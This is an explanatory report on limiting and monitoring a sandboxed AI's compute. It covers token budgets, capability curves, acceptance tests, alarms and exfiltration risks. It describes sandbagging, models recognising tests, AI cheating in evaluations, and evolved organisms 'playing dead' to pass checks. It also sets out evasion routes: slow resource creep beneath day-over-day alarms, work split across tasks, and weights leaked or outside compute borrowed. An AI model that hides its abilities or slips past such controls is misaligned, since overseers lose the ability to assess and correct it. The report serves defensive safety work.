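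In Avida, a system inspired by Tierra, programs can earn extra processor time by performing logic functions. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, started each of 50 populations with 3,600 identical programs that could copy themselves but perform no logic functions. Nine functions earned rewards, from double speed for the easiest to 32 times the speed for the hardest. The hardest, EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and marks where they agree. Programs that could perform EQU evolved in 23 of the populations.

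The researchers then ran another 50 populations in which only EQU earned a reward, and it never evolved. These populations went through more variants on average than the earlier ones, 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million, so too little searching doesn't explain the failure. Without rewards for simpler functions, selection didn't preserve the parts that EQU needs. An operator who wants more interesting behaviour may therefore get further by adding useful intermediate goals to the world than by allowing more computation.

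Such goals can also help an AI improve itself. In Tierra and Avida, novelty came from the same process that made the programs better at reproducing, so an operator who prevents all self-modification also loses this source of novelty. Although the programs were novel, none could hold a conversation or make a plan.

Ray also contained the programs by writing them for a computer that exists only in software. To the real machine they were data, like the text in a word processor. Ray worried that programs evolving in a real computer's machine code might become viruses that would be hard to eradicate.

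### Organisms that played dead

The researcher Charles Ofria once tried to stop digital organisms from becoming faster at copying themselves, so he could study how they coped with harmful mutations. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, the software paused after every mutation and tested the mutant in a separate environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the software deleted it.

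Copying rates stayed level at first, then began to rise again. Ofria found that the test always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to recognise them and stop copying themselves. They looked dead in the test but were copying faster than ever in the main population.

Ofria next used the same random mix of inputs in the test as in the main environment. This helped, but organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped them up. One that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could later reproduce faster in the main population. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the main population and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

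These organisms were unaware of the test; the deletions removed those that showed their speed and left the rest. Something similar could happen if developers kept retraining a sandboxed model and discarded every version that visibly improved. A language model might also recognise a test from much subtler signs than a repeated input. An observer should therefore collect as much evidence as possible from the AI's ordinary behaviour in the simulation, rather than rely on a separate test.

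### Towns of language models

Simulated societies of language-model agents show much more of the behaviour that Tierra lacks. In Emergence World, the agents have more than 120 tools and three kinds of memory, and they can vote on laws, create new tools and remove one another. Akkil and colleagues ran five of these worlds with the same roles and starting conditions but different models. Each run was planned to last 15 real days.

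The results differed widely. Fortune (2026) reports that the world run by Claude became a largely stable democracy with no crime, while the one run by Grok had 183 crimes and died out within four days. Gizmodo reports that the agents in the GPT-5-mini world committed only two crimes and proposed only two new rules, but failed to do what they needed to survive, and all ten were dead within a week. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reports that all ten agents survived in the Gemini world despite conflict and property destruction, while three survived in a world with a mixture of models. The town had a police station, but reporting a crime there had no effect.

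Each world was run only once, so chance could explain some of these differences. Even so, the GPT-5-mini world shows that a long list of tools doesn't guarantee rich behaviour. Akkil and colleagues also found that the worlds had visibly diverged within the first week, so an operator who can afford only a one-week run may still see such differences.

Regmi and colleagues found that their 100 agents' ranking by wealth changed slowly enough to look fixed in a short run. The correlation between the first and last rankings was 0.964 after two simulated weeks, 0.832 after 12 weeks, and 0.752 in the only run of 26 weeks.

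The town remained sluggish in other ways. When tourists arrived twelve times as often, business revenue was 4.6 times as high, but wages were almost unchanged. Twenty agents who received a cash grant still held about 97% of it nearly two weeks later. Attempts to invite another agent to talk failed at least 94% of the time, so counting the attempts in the log would greatly overstate how social the town was.

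*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) describes a much simpler world of five agents running on local models of 4 to 9 billion weights. Each simulated day, an agent either attempts a multiple-choice question as its "job", gives energy to another agent, or does nothing. Generating each token uses energy, and an agent that runs out switches off until another agent donates some.

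When each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy, none donated any. The three smaller agents lasted all 30 days, while the two larger ones first ran out of energy after about 14 and 5 days on average. When the goal was to maximise the group's total, even this small world produced generosity and sacrifice, some of it wasteful. The smaller agents spent so much energy reviving the larger ones that some of the smaller ones switched off too.

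The two studies give conflicting evidence about how much a limit on memory would matter. Regmi and colleagues detected no effect on their measures when they removed the agents' memories, though replacing the model changed every measure. In the Energy Society, competitive agents chose hard jobs 57% of the time without memories, compared with 38% with them, apparently because they couldn't learn from their failures. An operator can't assume that a limit is harmless just because one set of measurements stayed the same.

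The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes much larger societies: AgentSociety, with over 10,000 agents, and OASIS, a social media simulation with up to a million. The book treats scale as a trade-off between computing power, running time, the number of agents and the accuracy of each one. AgentSociety, for example, controls its agents' behaviour more strictly to run so many.

Small societies lack some conditions found in large ones. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) notes that in a large population, the same two agents may never meet again. Gossip has sustained cooperation in groups of five or nine language-model agents, but that doesn't show it would do so in a city-sized population.

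### Ways to spend a fixed budget

Suppose an operator has 30 days on a machine limited to 10^12 FLOP/s, which comes to about 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP. If the agents live as they did in the lakeside town, at 5,200 tokens per simulated hour, the operator can buy the following amounts of simulated time:

| Model | Tokens in 30 days | One agent | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights | 18.5 million | 148 days | 15 days | 1.5 days |
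| 7 billion weights | 185 million | 4 years | 148 days | 15 days |

One large model is better than many small ones for studying long plans. Each step of a difficult plan often depends on the last, as in Sandberg's example of calculating the paths of three bodies that attract one another, so a hundred weak planners working together may not match one good planner.

Running many small models together produces more social interaction, but the results mostly reflect how small models interact. An operator who wants to understand a particular large model can't replace it with a smaller one, because the choice of model had a strong effect in both Emergence World and the lakeside town.

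A mixed society, with one agent running on the large model and nine on the small one, is a reasonable compromise. It would use about 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP per simulated hour, so the budget would last 78 simulated days, compared with only 15 for ten large agents. The operator could also split the 78 days into five runs of about 15 days each, to see which results recur. Regmi and colleagues faced a similar choice. They had planned 30 one-week runs for each condition, but after moving to their own hardware they did nine two-week runs.

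However, an agent's behaviour can depend on the other agents around it. Akkil and colleagues found that agents running the same model behaved differently in the mixed world than when all the agents ran that model. A large model surrounded by weaker ones might never meet an agent capable of deceiving it or helping it with a difficult plan.

A simpler world saves far more compute. Judging by the energy they used, the five agents in the Energy Society generated about 900,000 tokens in a 30-day run when all of them stayed active. For models of their sizes, that takes roughly 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP, or less than three and a half hours at 10^12 FLOP/s. The budget would cover about 200 such runs, though processing the text the agents read would reduce that number. But the agents have only three kinds of action and no places to move between.

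The background population can need even less compute. A society of a thousand language-model agents can cost tens of dollars and take tens of hours per run, according to *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026), which replaces each agent with a formula that has 2 to 12 adjustable numbers. A few hundred to a few thousand answers from a real language model are enough to fit the formula, and the whole society then runs on a laptop.

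These stand-ins work well when every agent reacts to the same fact about the whole population, such as the inflation rate. The error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of agents. When agents react mainly to their neighbours, the error stops shrinking and can even grow. A formula could therefore replace a crowd of shoppers whose total spending sets prices, but not the observed AI's friends, rivals and accomplices.

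Itkin also describes a check that takes almost no resources. Before crediting an AI with an interesting pattern, an operator can run the simulation with random or unchanging agents to see whether the pattern appears anyway. For example, an earlier simulated economy, EconAgent, seemed to reproduce Okun's law, a relationship between unemployment and economic output. Itkin found that the relationship appears even if the agents make no real decisions, because the simulation's accounting guarantees it.

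### Scarce processors inside the simulated world

Another suggestion is to make processing power scarce inside the simulation. For instance, processors there might require a mineral so rare that only a few could be built. An AI trying to build a bigger computer would run out of material.

But a simulated processor is only an entry in the simulated world's records, and the AI runs on real hardware. Generating each token takes the same number of real operations whether the AI owns a thousand simulated processors or none. If the AI spent a month working out how to get more of the mineral, it would use real computation the whole time. The mineral shortage would limit real computation only if the simulated processors actually ran programs for the AI, and even then it would limit only the computation those programs used.

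The Energy Society makes a closer connection, because real tokens cost simulated energy. The price of a call to the model is

*C* = 0.015 × *T* × √*S*

where *T* is the number of tokens generated and *S* is the model's size in billions of weights. A model with 4 billion weights therefore pays 0.03 units per token. The agents can earn more energy, though. In the competitive version, the three smaller agents earned between 1.1 and 1.4 units for each one they spent, and used about 12,400 tokens a day between them. If each had solved a hard job every day, they would have earned 2,400 units, enough for 80,000 tokens. A more capable agent gets a larger allowance of computation, which is the opposite of what a sandbox operator wants.

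Avida's programs also get more computation by being capable, but they compete for shares of a fixed supply. *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life* describes processor time as the primary resource in Avida, and useful programs get a bonus. In the EQU experiments, the system ran an average of about 30 instructions per program in each round, however capable the programs became, so one program's bonus left less for the others. An operator could likewise divide a fixed number of tokens among language-model agents each day, with software outside the simulation keeping count.

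Tight limits can also reduce the behaviour an operator hoped to see. When researchers limited the processor time that repaired programs could use, an evolutionary repair tool called GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since sleeping used no processor time. An AI under similar pressure might learn to do as little as possible. It might also take an arbitrary shortage of processors as a hint that its world is a simulation.

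## Judging a system's abilities from what it does under a limit

Completing a task under a tight limit shows that an AI can do that task, but an AI that fails may either lack the ability or have run out of tokens. A limited run therefore gives a lower bound on the AI's ability, which may be much greater.

*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) gives an extreme example. With a budget of 115,000 output tokens, an agent succeeded in 1 of 48 attempts at construction tasks, because it used up the budget before writing anything. With twice the budget, it succeeded in 32 of 62. Anyone who had seen only the first 48 attempts would have concluded that the agent couldn't do the work.

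Successes also need checking, because a model that succeeds by cheating hasn't shown that it can do the task. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

### How much a token budget can hide

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) measured the size of the error. AISI gave leading models large token budgets on tests of hacking, software engineering, mathematics, academic knowledge and medicine, and tracked how scores rose as the models used more tokens. A capability curve plots performance against the compute allowed. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the final score is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

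AISI's narrow cyber tasks are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting security weaknesses. About 8% of these tasks took models at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), an earlier AISI report on work with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate. For example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. At that rate of about five percentage points per doubling, the same model would hardly ever succeed with 1 million tokens.

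*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) is the technical paper behind the comparison of benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues let models keep submitting answers until they solved the task, ran out of tokens or began to repeat themselves. The table gives the average gain from raising the token budget above its usual level. AISI listed a second paper, on decomposing the curves, as forthcoming.

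| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Raised to | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, programming | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench, computer-terminal tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench, medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

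The gains on the two software benchmarks are small because their usual token budgets are already large. Performance on them rose by about 25% between 1 and 10 million tokens, and a sandbox's budget is more likely to be in that lower range.

On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests extra compute helps most when an AI can check its own work, for instance by running code, and little when feedback is weak. But models can exceed this plateau. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same budget among ten separate attempts, the share of conversations in which at least one answer passed a fixed mark rose from 50% to 78%. The AI would still need a way to tell which answer was best. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that ten leading models also had difficulty picking their best answer, and that their performance plateaued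 in longer runs.

### The 80% time horizon

AISI uses a stricter version of METR's time horizon, with a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. A model's 80% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks the model has an 80% chance of completing.

Researchers estimate a horizon by testing a model on many tasks whose human completion times they know. As *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains, they fit an S-shaped curve of success against the logarithm of human time and read off the time at which the curve crosses the chosen success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026).

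For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon from about 2 to 14 hours. Another recent model's horizon went from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. A separate group, Lyptus Research, found that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon at a 50% success rate grew from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget rose from 2 to 10 million tokens, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

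The 14-hour estimate is the least certain of these. In May 2026 the longest task in AISI's suite took a person 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more, so the estimate seems to be longer than any task the models had attempted.

The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the past year, horizons grew about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the lower budget, which was AISI's estimate in February 2026, they would double about every 2.9 months at the higher one. An operator who scheduled reviews using the 4.7-month figure would hold them too rarely.

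### Why a cap removes the longest tasks first

AISI compared how long 289 software and cyber tasks take people with the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve each one. The tokens needed rose roughly in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend, and AISI has tested it only in these two fields.

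AISI also gives round numbers: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These rise faster than the fitted relation, under which a 40-hour week takes at most 40 times as many tokens as an hour. If an hour takes a few million tokens, a week would then take no more than a few hundred million.

The next table assumes that an hour-long task needs at least 1 million tokens. The last column gives the time at seven tokens per second, the speed of the sandbox in earlier sections.

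| Time for a person | Tokens needed | Time in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 170,000 to 290,000 | 7 to 11 hours |
| 1 hour | 1 million | 40 hours |
| 8 hours | 4 to 8 million | 7 to 13 days |
| 20 hours | 8 to 20 million | 13 to 33 days |
| 57 hours | 17 to 57 million | 4 to 13 weeks |

On this scale, a cap of 2.5 million tokens allows a full attempt at tasks that take a person up to about four hours, but cuts off every longer task. One longer task is The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

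The times in the table could be too long, because AISI's budgets count earlier text again each time the model rereads it, while a computer can store and reuse much of its work from processing that text. In one successful run in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, the text counted at each step grew to 164,000 tokens, but the computer typically had to process only about 2,900 new tokens per step.

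The 57 hours in the last row is the average expert effort for the 134 tasks in *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed research team that includes machine-learning research. Research takes so long partly because every change needs testing. Testing each new version of the SICA coding agent took about 25 million tokens. A budget that looks generous for conversation can therefore be too small to show whether an AI can do the work through which it might improve itself. It would still show short improvements, such as a useful note.

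Models also fail at long tasks for reasons other than running out of tokens. If tokens were the only constraint, then by AISI's relation a budget twenty times as large would have made the 80% horizon at least twenty times as long. The horizon grew only sevenfold, so something else was already limiting the models at the higher budget.

### The same cap from the AI's side

If a cap prevents an AI from showing an ability to observers, it also prevents the AI from using that ability. For example, if a 57-hour research project needs at least 17 million tokens, an AI with only 2 million can't finish it, however talented the AI is. For safety inside the sandbox, this matters more than knowing exactly what the AI could do with a larger budget.

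The protection depends on the cap covering the whole project. A cap on each task is much weaker if the AI can keep notes between tasks, because it can do a tenth of the work in each of ten tasks. An operator who sees ten ordinary tasks may not notice that they add up to a long piece of research.

The protection also ends when the AI leaves the sandbox. A computer a thousand times as fast could process 50 million tokens in two hours instead of 83 days. Computing power that an AI could use immediately if a limit were lifted or evaded is called a hardware overhang. A developer who approves a model for release because it had a two-hour horizon in the sandbox might release one with a 14-hour horizon. The developer needs to retest the model with the compute its users will have.

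### Building a capability curve

Suppose an operator tests a sandboxed model once on each of 100 tasks, with up to 80,000 tokens per task. At seven tokens per second, this takes at most about 13 days. The operator doesn't need separate runs for smaller budgets, because recording how many tokens the model had used when it solved each task is enough to plot the share of tasks solved against the token budget.

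| Budget per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 20% |
| 20,000 tokens | 28% |
| 40,000 tokens | 36% |
| 80,000 tokens | 44% |

A run that reaches the cap shouldn't count as proof that the task is impossible. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) treats such a run as a censored observation, meaning that the task needs some unknown amount more than the budget.

To look for a plateau, McFadyen and colleagues measure the growth over the last doubling:

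*g* = (*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2)) / log₁₀ 2

where *y* is the score in percentage points and *B* is the largest budget. They describe growth as weak if *g* is below 1 point per tenfold increase in budget. Here *g* is 8/0.301, or about 27, so the curve is nowhere near a plateau.

This test needs a lot of data. A value of 1 corresponds to a gain of only 0.3 points over the last doubling, but with 100 runs the smallest gain that can show up is a whole point. If the model had solved nothing new between 40,000 and 80,000 tokens, the curve would look flat, even though the true gain could easily be two or three points.

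A straight line through the first and last rows predicts a score of 68% at 640,000 tokens. Chance variation in the 100 results gives a 95% range of about 52% to 84%, assuming the curve stays straight. The curve must bend by about 10 million tokens, where the line reaches 100%. The operator can report the forecast for 640,000 tokens with its range, but can't tell from the data where between there and 10 million the curve would bend.

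### Separating inability from lack of budget

In this example the model failed 56 tasks. Suppose it was still working on 30 of them when it reached the cap, and gave up on the other 26 after repeating a wrong answer. The operator can rerun the 30 with 320,000 tokens each, which takes at most another 16 days. If the model then solves 15, half of those failures were due to the budget. If it solves none, its chance of success on similar tasks at that budget is probably below 10%. That is fairly good evidence that the model can't solve such tasks, but only for budgets up to 320,000 tokens.

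How a run ends is a useful clue to a system's abilities. When McFadyen and colleagues didn't tell models whether their answers were correct, about a third of TerminalBench runs used up the budget. On HealthBench, every run ended with repeated answers.

Reaching the cap doesn't always mean more tokens would help, though. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026) raised the number of steps from 15 to 100 for models small enough to run locally. Most improved little or not at all. They more often declared success when they had failed, instead of running out of steps.

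An agent that stops early may still be able to improve. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 665 runs on research-engineering tasks with budgets of 2 to 12 hours. In two thirds of the runs, the agent quit before its time was up. Other runs of the same model on the same task, with similar scores at that moment, gained another 4.8 points on average by the deadline. Early quitting caused 28% of the flattening in the average curve, so part of the plateau didn't reflect a limit on ability. Restarting an agent whenever it quit raised the final score by 4.4 points.

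A plateau can also come from the model's settings. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026) compared five levels of reasoning effort on circuit-design tasks. At the two highest levels, the success rate rose by 6 and 10 points after the first two hours, while at the other three it didn't rise.

Testing a single copy can understate what several copies can do together. In *Agensh* (2026), one agent passed 34% of the tests in a software task within six hours, while 1,024 agents working together passed 55%. An operator who plans to run several copies has to test them together.

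Some failures have nothing to do with ability or budget. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that AISI staff found refusals and faulty tools when they examined 6,390 records of test runs. Reading the records of failed runs is slow, but it is often the only way to find such problems.

An operator can save some compute by repeating tests only where the results are still uncertain. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) describes a program that does this and that skipped 57% to 97% of the planned runs in trials. It requires more data when the success rate is below 1%, because a single rare success may be what the test is meant to find. For the same reason, Irregular's suggestion to find the budget with the lowest cost per success works poorly here. That budget helps estimate what an attack would cost, but one expensive success could be enough for an AI to improve itself.

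Even so, the whole month of testing in the example provides little evidence about the system's ability to do research. If an hour-long task takes 1 million tokens, 320,000 tokens correspond to tasks that take a person 12 to 19 minutes. Measuring the ability to do a 57-hour project requires a much faster isolated machine.

### Forecasting expensive runs from cheap ones

Since long tests are expensive, AISI is looking for ways to predict their results from shorter ones. The best results so far are for averages over many tasks. In EdgeBench, five models worked on each task for 12 hours, and the average score closely followed the curve

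*S*(*t*) = *S*ₘₐₓ / (1 + (*t*ₘᵢ𝒹/*t*)^*β*)

where *t* is the working time, *S*ₘₐₓ is the highest score the curve approaches, *t*ₘᵢ𝒹 is the time it takes to reach half that score, and *β* sets how steeply it rises. A curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the average score for the remaining time to within one point out of 100.

That forecast covers less than a doubling of time, while a sandbox operator may need to predict performance with twenty or a thousand times the budget. Early data can be almost useless for such predictions. Suppose *β* is 1, model A has a ceiling of 40 points and a midpoint of 10 hours, and model B has a ceiling of 100 points and a midpoint of 25 hours. After one hour, A scores 3.6 and B scores 3.8, a difference too small for any ordinary test to detect. After 100 hours, A scores 36 and B scores 80.

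Single runs are even harder to forecast, because progress often comes in sudden jumps. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tried to forecast research agents' scores from the first 5% to 20% of a run. No method did better than assuming the agent would make no further progress. Combining several runs of each task worked better. Given the first fifth of every run, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the tasks by how much improvement was still to come, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the true one. Its error in predicting the typical final score was about a third smaller than the error from assuming no further progress. An operator could use such a forecast to choose which abilities to test with a larger budget.

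Forecasts of what happens after many attempts have a similar weakness. A model that fails a task 16 times may be unable to do it, or may have a 1 in 500 chance of success on each attempt. In the second case, it had only a 3% chance of succeeding in 16 attempts, but it has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000. Singh and Singh (2026) proved in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that adding more tasks doesn't generally solve this problem if the number of attempts per task stays the same. In four sets of real results, 16 attempts per task left the failure rate after 1,000 attempts uncertain by factors from 1.5 to over 2,600. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that common forecasting formulas are also very inaccurate over this range.

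Developers can also forecast a system's abilities from smaller models or other tests. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), smaller models gave useful forecasts of a larger model's success rate if their training compute was within a factor of about 100 of the larger model's. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined scores from 38 benchmarks into a single measure of capability, which explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. Ordinary benchmarks can therefore give a quick first estimate of a system's time horizon, but that estimate still assumes a budget similar to METR's.

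### When a model does worse than it can

All these methods assume that the model is trying to do well. But a model might fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It could have a reason to do so if its operator tightened the limits after good results in programming or AI research, or relaxed them after poor results.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, looks much like inability. The model stops early, gives a wrong answer and leaves most of its budget unused. Its capability curve stays flat as the budget grows, so a budget sweep alone can't detect sandbagging. AISI compared ten detection methods in December 2025.

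The model could do well in ordinary conversation and fail only when it recognises a test, much as Ofria's digital organisms evolved to do without any awareness. Recognising a test may not be difficult. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent called OpenClaw, running in one of its sandboxes, had worked out the organisation's name and a human operator's identity despite some initial precautions.

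One check for sandbagging is to compare a model's score in AI research with what its other scores predict, using Ho and colleagues' method. An unusually low score would be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove sandbagging, because models have real weaknesses. Several Claude models, for instance, did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a benchmark that involves images, probably because Anthropic had concentrated on other abilities.

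Another check is to train an isolated copy briefly on correct solutions. If a few examples produce a very large improvement, the model probably had most of the ability already. This is stronger evidence than a low score, but the operator has to delete the copy afterwards because the training may have made it more capable than the original.

Long tasks require many tokens, so a token limit offers some protection even if the model hides its abilities. Every model AISI tested needed at least 30 million tokens to complete The Last Ones. A sandboxed AI limited to 3 million would have to be ten times as efficient as any of them to complete it. The operator should update this comparison whenever a more efficient model appears.

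## Checking that the limits hold and revising them

A limit can fail because someone set a quota wrongly or overlooked a processor. A limit that works as intended can also stop restraining the AI's self-improvement, because the AI has reached other computers or because better software gets more out of the same hardware. Faulty quotas are easier to deal with, since an operator can find most of them before the AI runs.

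### Testing the sandbox before the AI runs

In an acceptance test, the operator runs ordinary programs in the sandbox that try to exceed each limit, and starts the AI only if every attempt fails. The AI should be kept outside the sandbox during the test. Turchin points out that the Chernobyl disaster happened during a simulated accident, and switching off safeguards around a running AI could go wrong in a similar way.

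For a sandbox limited to 10^12 FLOP/s, the tests might look like this:

| Limit | What the test program does | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Multiplies two tables of numbers, each with 10,000 rows and columns | It takes at least two seconds |
| Total budget | Keeps computing and starts new programs as it goes | All the programs stop at the budget, and a restart doesn't reset the count |
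| Working memory | Fills memory with random data, a gigabyte at a time | The system refuses more at the cap |
| Storage | Writes files until the system refuses, then restarts | Only the permitted amount survives |
| Read-only weights | Tries to change one weight, on disk and in working memory | Both attempts fail and set off an alarm |
| Isolation | Tries to contact a test server outside | Nothing reaches the server |

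The multiplication takes 2 × 10^12 operations. An unrestricted A100 could finish it in about six milliseconds, so a missing speed limit would be obvious. The program should repeat the test in every number format the chip supports, because a limit on one format may not cover another. The operator can test the total budget without waiting a month by temporarily setting it to 10^15 FLOP, which the machine uses up in 17 minutes.

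The programs should also push against all the limits at once. For example, an operating system that runs out of working memory may move data to disk, which would let a program exceed the memory cap without an error. The operator should switch off the software that counts operations to check that everything else stops when the count does. Turchin suggests a similar rule for the power supply, which would cut out unless a person confirmed every hour or so that it should stay on.

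If a quota fails one time in a hundred, 20 tests will miss the fault about 82% of the time, while 300 tests will miss it only about 5%. Ordinary programs can run hundreds of short tests overnight, so there is little reason to stop at 20. The operator should repeat the tests after every software update. Even then, a capable AI may find a way around the limits that the test writers didn't anticipate.

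### Accounting for every processor and store

An operator can't set a quota for a processor it doesn't know about. Besides its main processor and GPU, a server usually has small processors in its network card and disks, and often a management controller, with its own memory and network connection, that lets staff restart the machine remotely. The operator should record how fast each part is, how much it can store, whether the AI can write to it and what it retains without power, though removing a part is usually safer than limiting it.

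Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose something similar for whole companies, so that outsiders can verify a slowdown in AI development. Each company would keep a database recording all its compute in GPU-hours and the purpose of each job. Dean and Larsen argue that a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. That may be accurate enough for a company, but not for a sandbox, where 6% of a single H100 is about 60 times the whole allowance of 10^12 FLOP/s.

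A power meter on the sandbox's supply provides an independent check. During the acceptance tests, the operator can record how much power the machine draws when idle and at its maximum permitted load. If it later draws more power than it did at that load, either a limit has failed or the inventory is incomplete.

### Alarms and false alarms

Once the AI is running, the operator needs alarms. Turchin lists about ten possible triggers, including growth in energy or memory use and any attempt to read or change the AI's source code. Another is a sudden jump in the AI's estimate of how well it will achieve its goals, but a language model has no single number for this that an alarm could monitor. Turchin also suggests training a small neural network, on separate hardware, to recognise the AI's normal pattern of activity and report departures from it. The AI couldn't easily stay below this alarm's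 thresholds, because even the operator wouldn't know exactly what they were. Any alarm would stop the AI until people decided to restart it.

Stopping the AI at every alarm wastes time if the alarms are often wrong. Suppose a monitor checks memory use once a minute and raises a false alarm on one in 10,000 harmless readings. A thirty-day run has 43,200 readings, so the monitor will stop the AI needlessly about four times. If only one run in a hundred involves a real attempt at self-improvement, staff will investigate more than 400 false alarms for each real one, and they will probably become less careful as they go.

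An alarm on reading source code has a similar problem, because most of a coding agent's work is reading source code. The alarm works better if it covers only files that no assigned task requires, such as the AI's own scaffold and the settings for its quotas. Turchin suggests adding decoys, such as a fake copy of the AI's source code or an apparent offer of more memory. An AI that falls for a decoy probably went looking for it, though a curious agent might open a decoy file while listing a folder. Turchin expects a more advanced AI to recognise the decoys.

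Gradual change is harder to catch. If an alarm compares each day's energy use with the day before and goes off at a 10% rise, an AI can increase its use by 1% a day without triggering it, and after thirty days it will be using 35% more. The operator should compare use with the level in the acceptance tests instead, and add up small excesses over time. Engineers use a method called a cumulative sum for this:

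*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − 102.5)

Here *x*ₜ is the energy used on day *t*, as a percentage of the normal level. Suppose it averages 100 with a standard deviation of 5, and the alarm goes off when *S* exceeds 25. If average use rises to 105, *S* grows by about 2.5 a day and sets off the alarm after about ten days. A simpler alarm that goes off whenever a single day's reading exceeds 115 would take about 44 days on average to detect the same change. If the daily readings are independent and normally distributed, either alarm gives a false warning only once every two or three years.

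The cumulative sum would still usually take a long time to detect a lasting increase of 2%. And none of these alarms can detect an AI that improves without using more resources, as the coding agent SICA did. So the operator also has to measure what the AI can do, which is slower and less certain. Ho and colleagues tried to detect sudden accelerations in AI progress from simulated benchmark scores. With moderate noise, their method detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of cases where there was none. They recommend using it only to prompt further investigation, and it would be too slow even for that in a sandbox that runs for a month.

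### Computing power outside the sandbox

A sound limit becomes irrelevant mainly when the AI gains access to computing power outside the sandbox. One H100 can do a month of the sandbox's work in under two hours. AI agents have already used computing resources that nobody had given them, so an operator should treat any network connection as a possible source of compute, even if it is there for another purpose.

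People can supply outside compute without meaning to. For example, an observer might take a data-analysis program the AI wrote and run it overnight on an office machine with an H100. In eight hours, the program can use more than four times the sandbox's monthly allowance. An observer who asks another AI to check the first one's work is also giving it compute. The operator can record every program and question that leaves the sandbox and deduct the computation they use from the AI's budget. Turchin recommends that no single person be able to release an AI and that someone supervise the operators, partly because an employee might steal the AI for personal gain.

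A small model is also easier to copy. Turchin notes that a petabyte-sized AI (a million gigabytes) couldn't leak out unnoticed, while one of a few gigabytes could. Copying a petabyte over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 93 days. Copying the imaginary model with 70 billion weights, stored at four bits per weight, takes less than five minutes.

A very narrow output channel restores much of the protection. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most about 17 bits, so at seven tokens per second, sending the model's 35 gigabytes as text would take about 75 years. The limit has to apply to the channel itself, because otherwise a program in the sandbox could send files much faster than the AI writes. It does little to stop short messages, since the AI can write a page of useful notes in about a minute.

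If other copies of the model already run elsewhere, the AI may need only a short message to get around its limits. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, points out that ordinary training leaves many copies of a model's weights on different chips, and calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. An operator who puts a publicly available model in a sandbox should assume that anyone who receives its notes can run a copy with as much compute as they can afford.

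### How better software weakens a fixed ceiling

If algorithmic efficiency grows *g*-fold a year, a fixed compute ceiling allows *g*^*t* times as much effective compute after *t* years. The table shows this growth at four published rates, and how often an operator would have to halve the ceiling to cancel it.

| Growth in efficiency per year | Worth of a fixed ceiling after two years | Time to halve the ceiling |
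|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9 times | 7.6 months |
| 6-fold | 36 times | 4.6 months |
| 16-fold | 256 times | 3 months |
| 60-fold | 3,600 times | 2 months |

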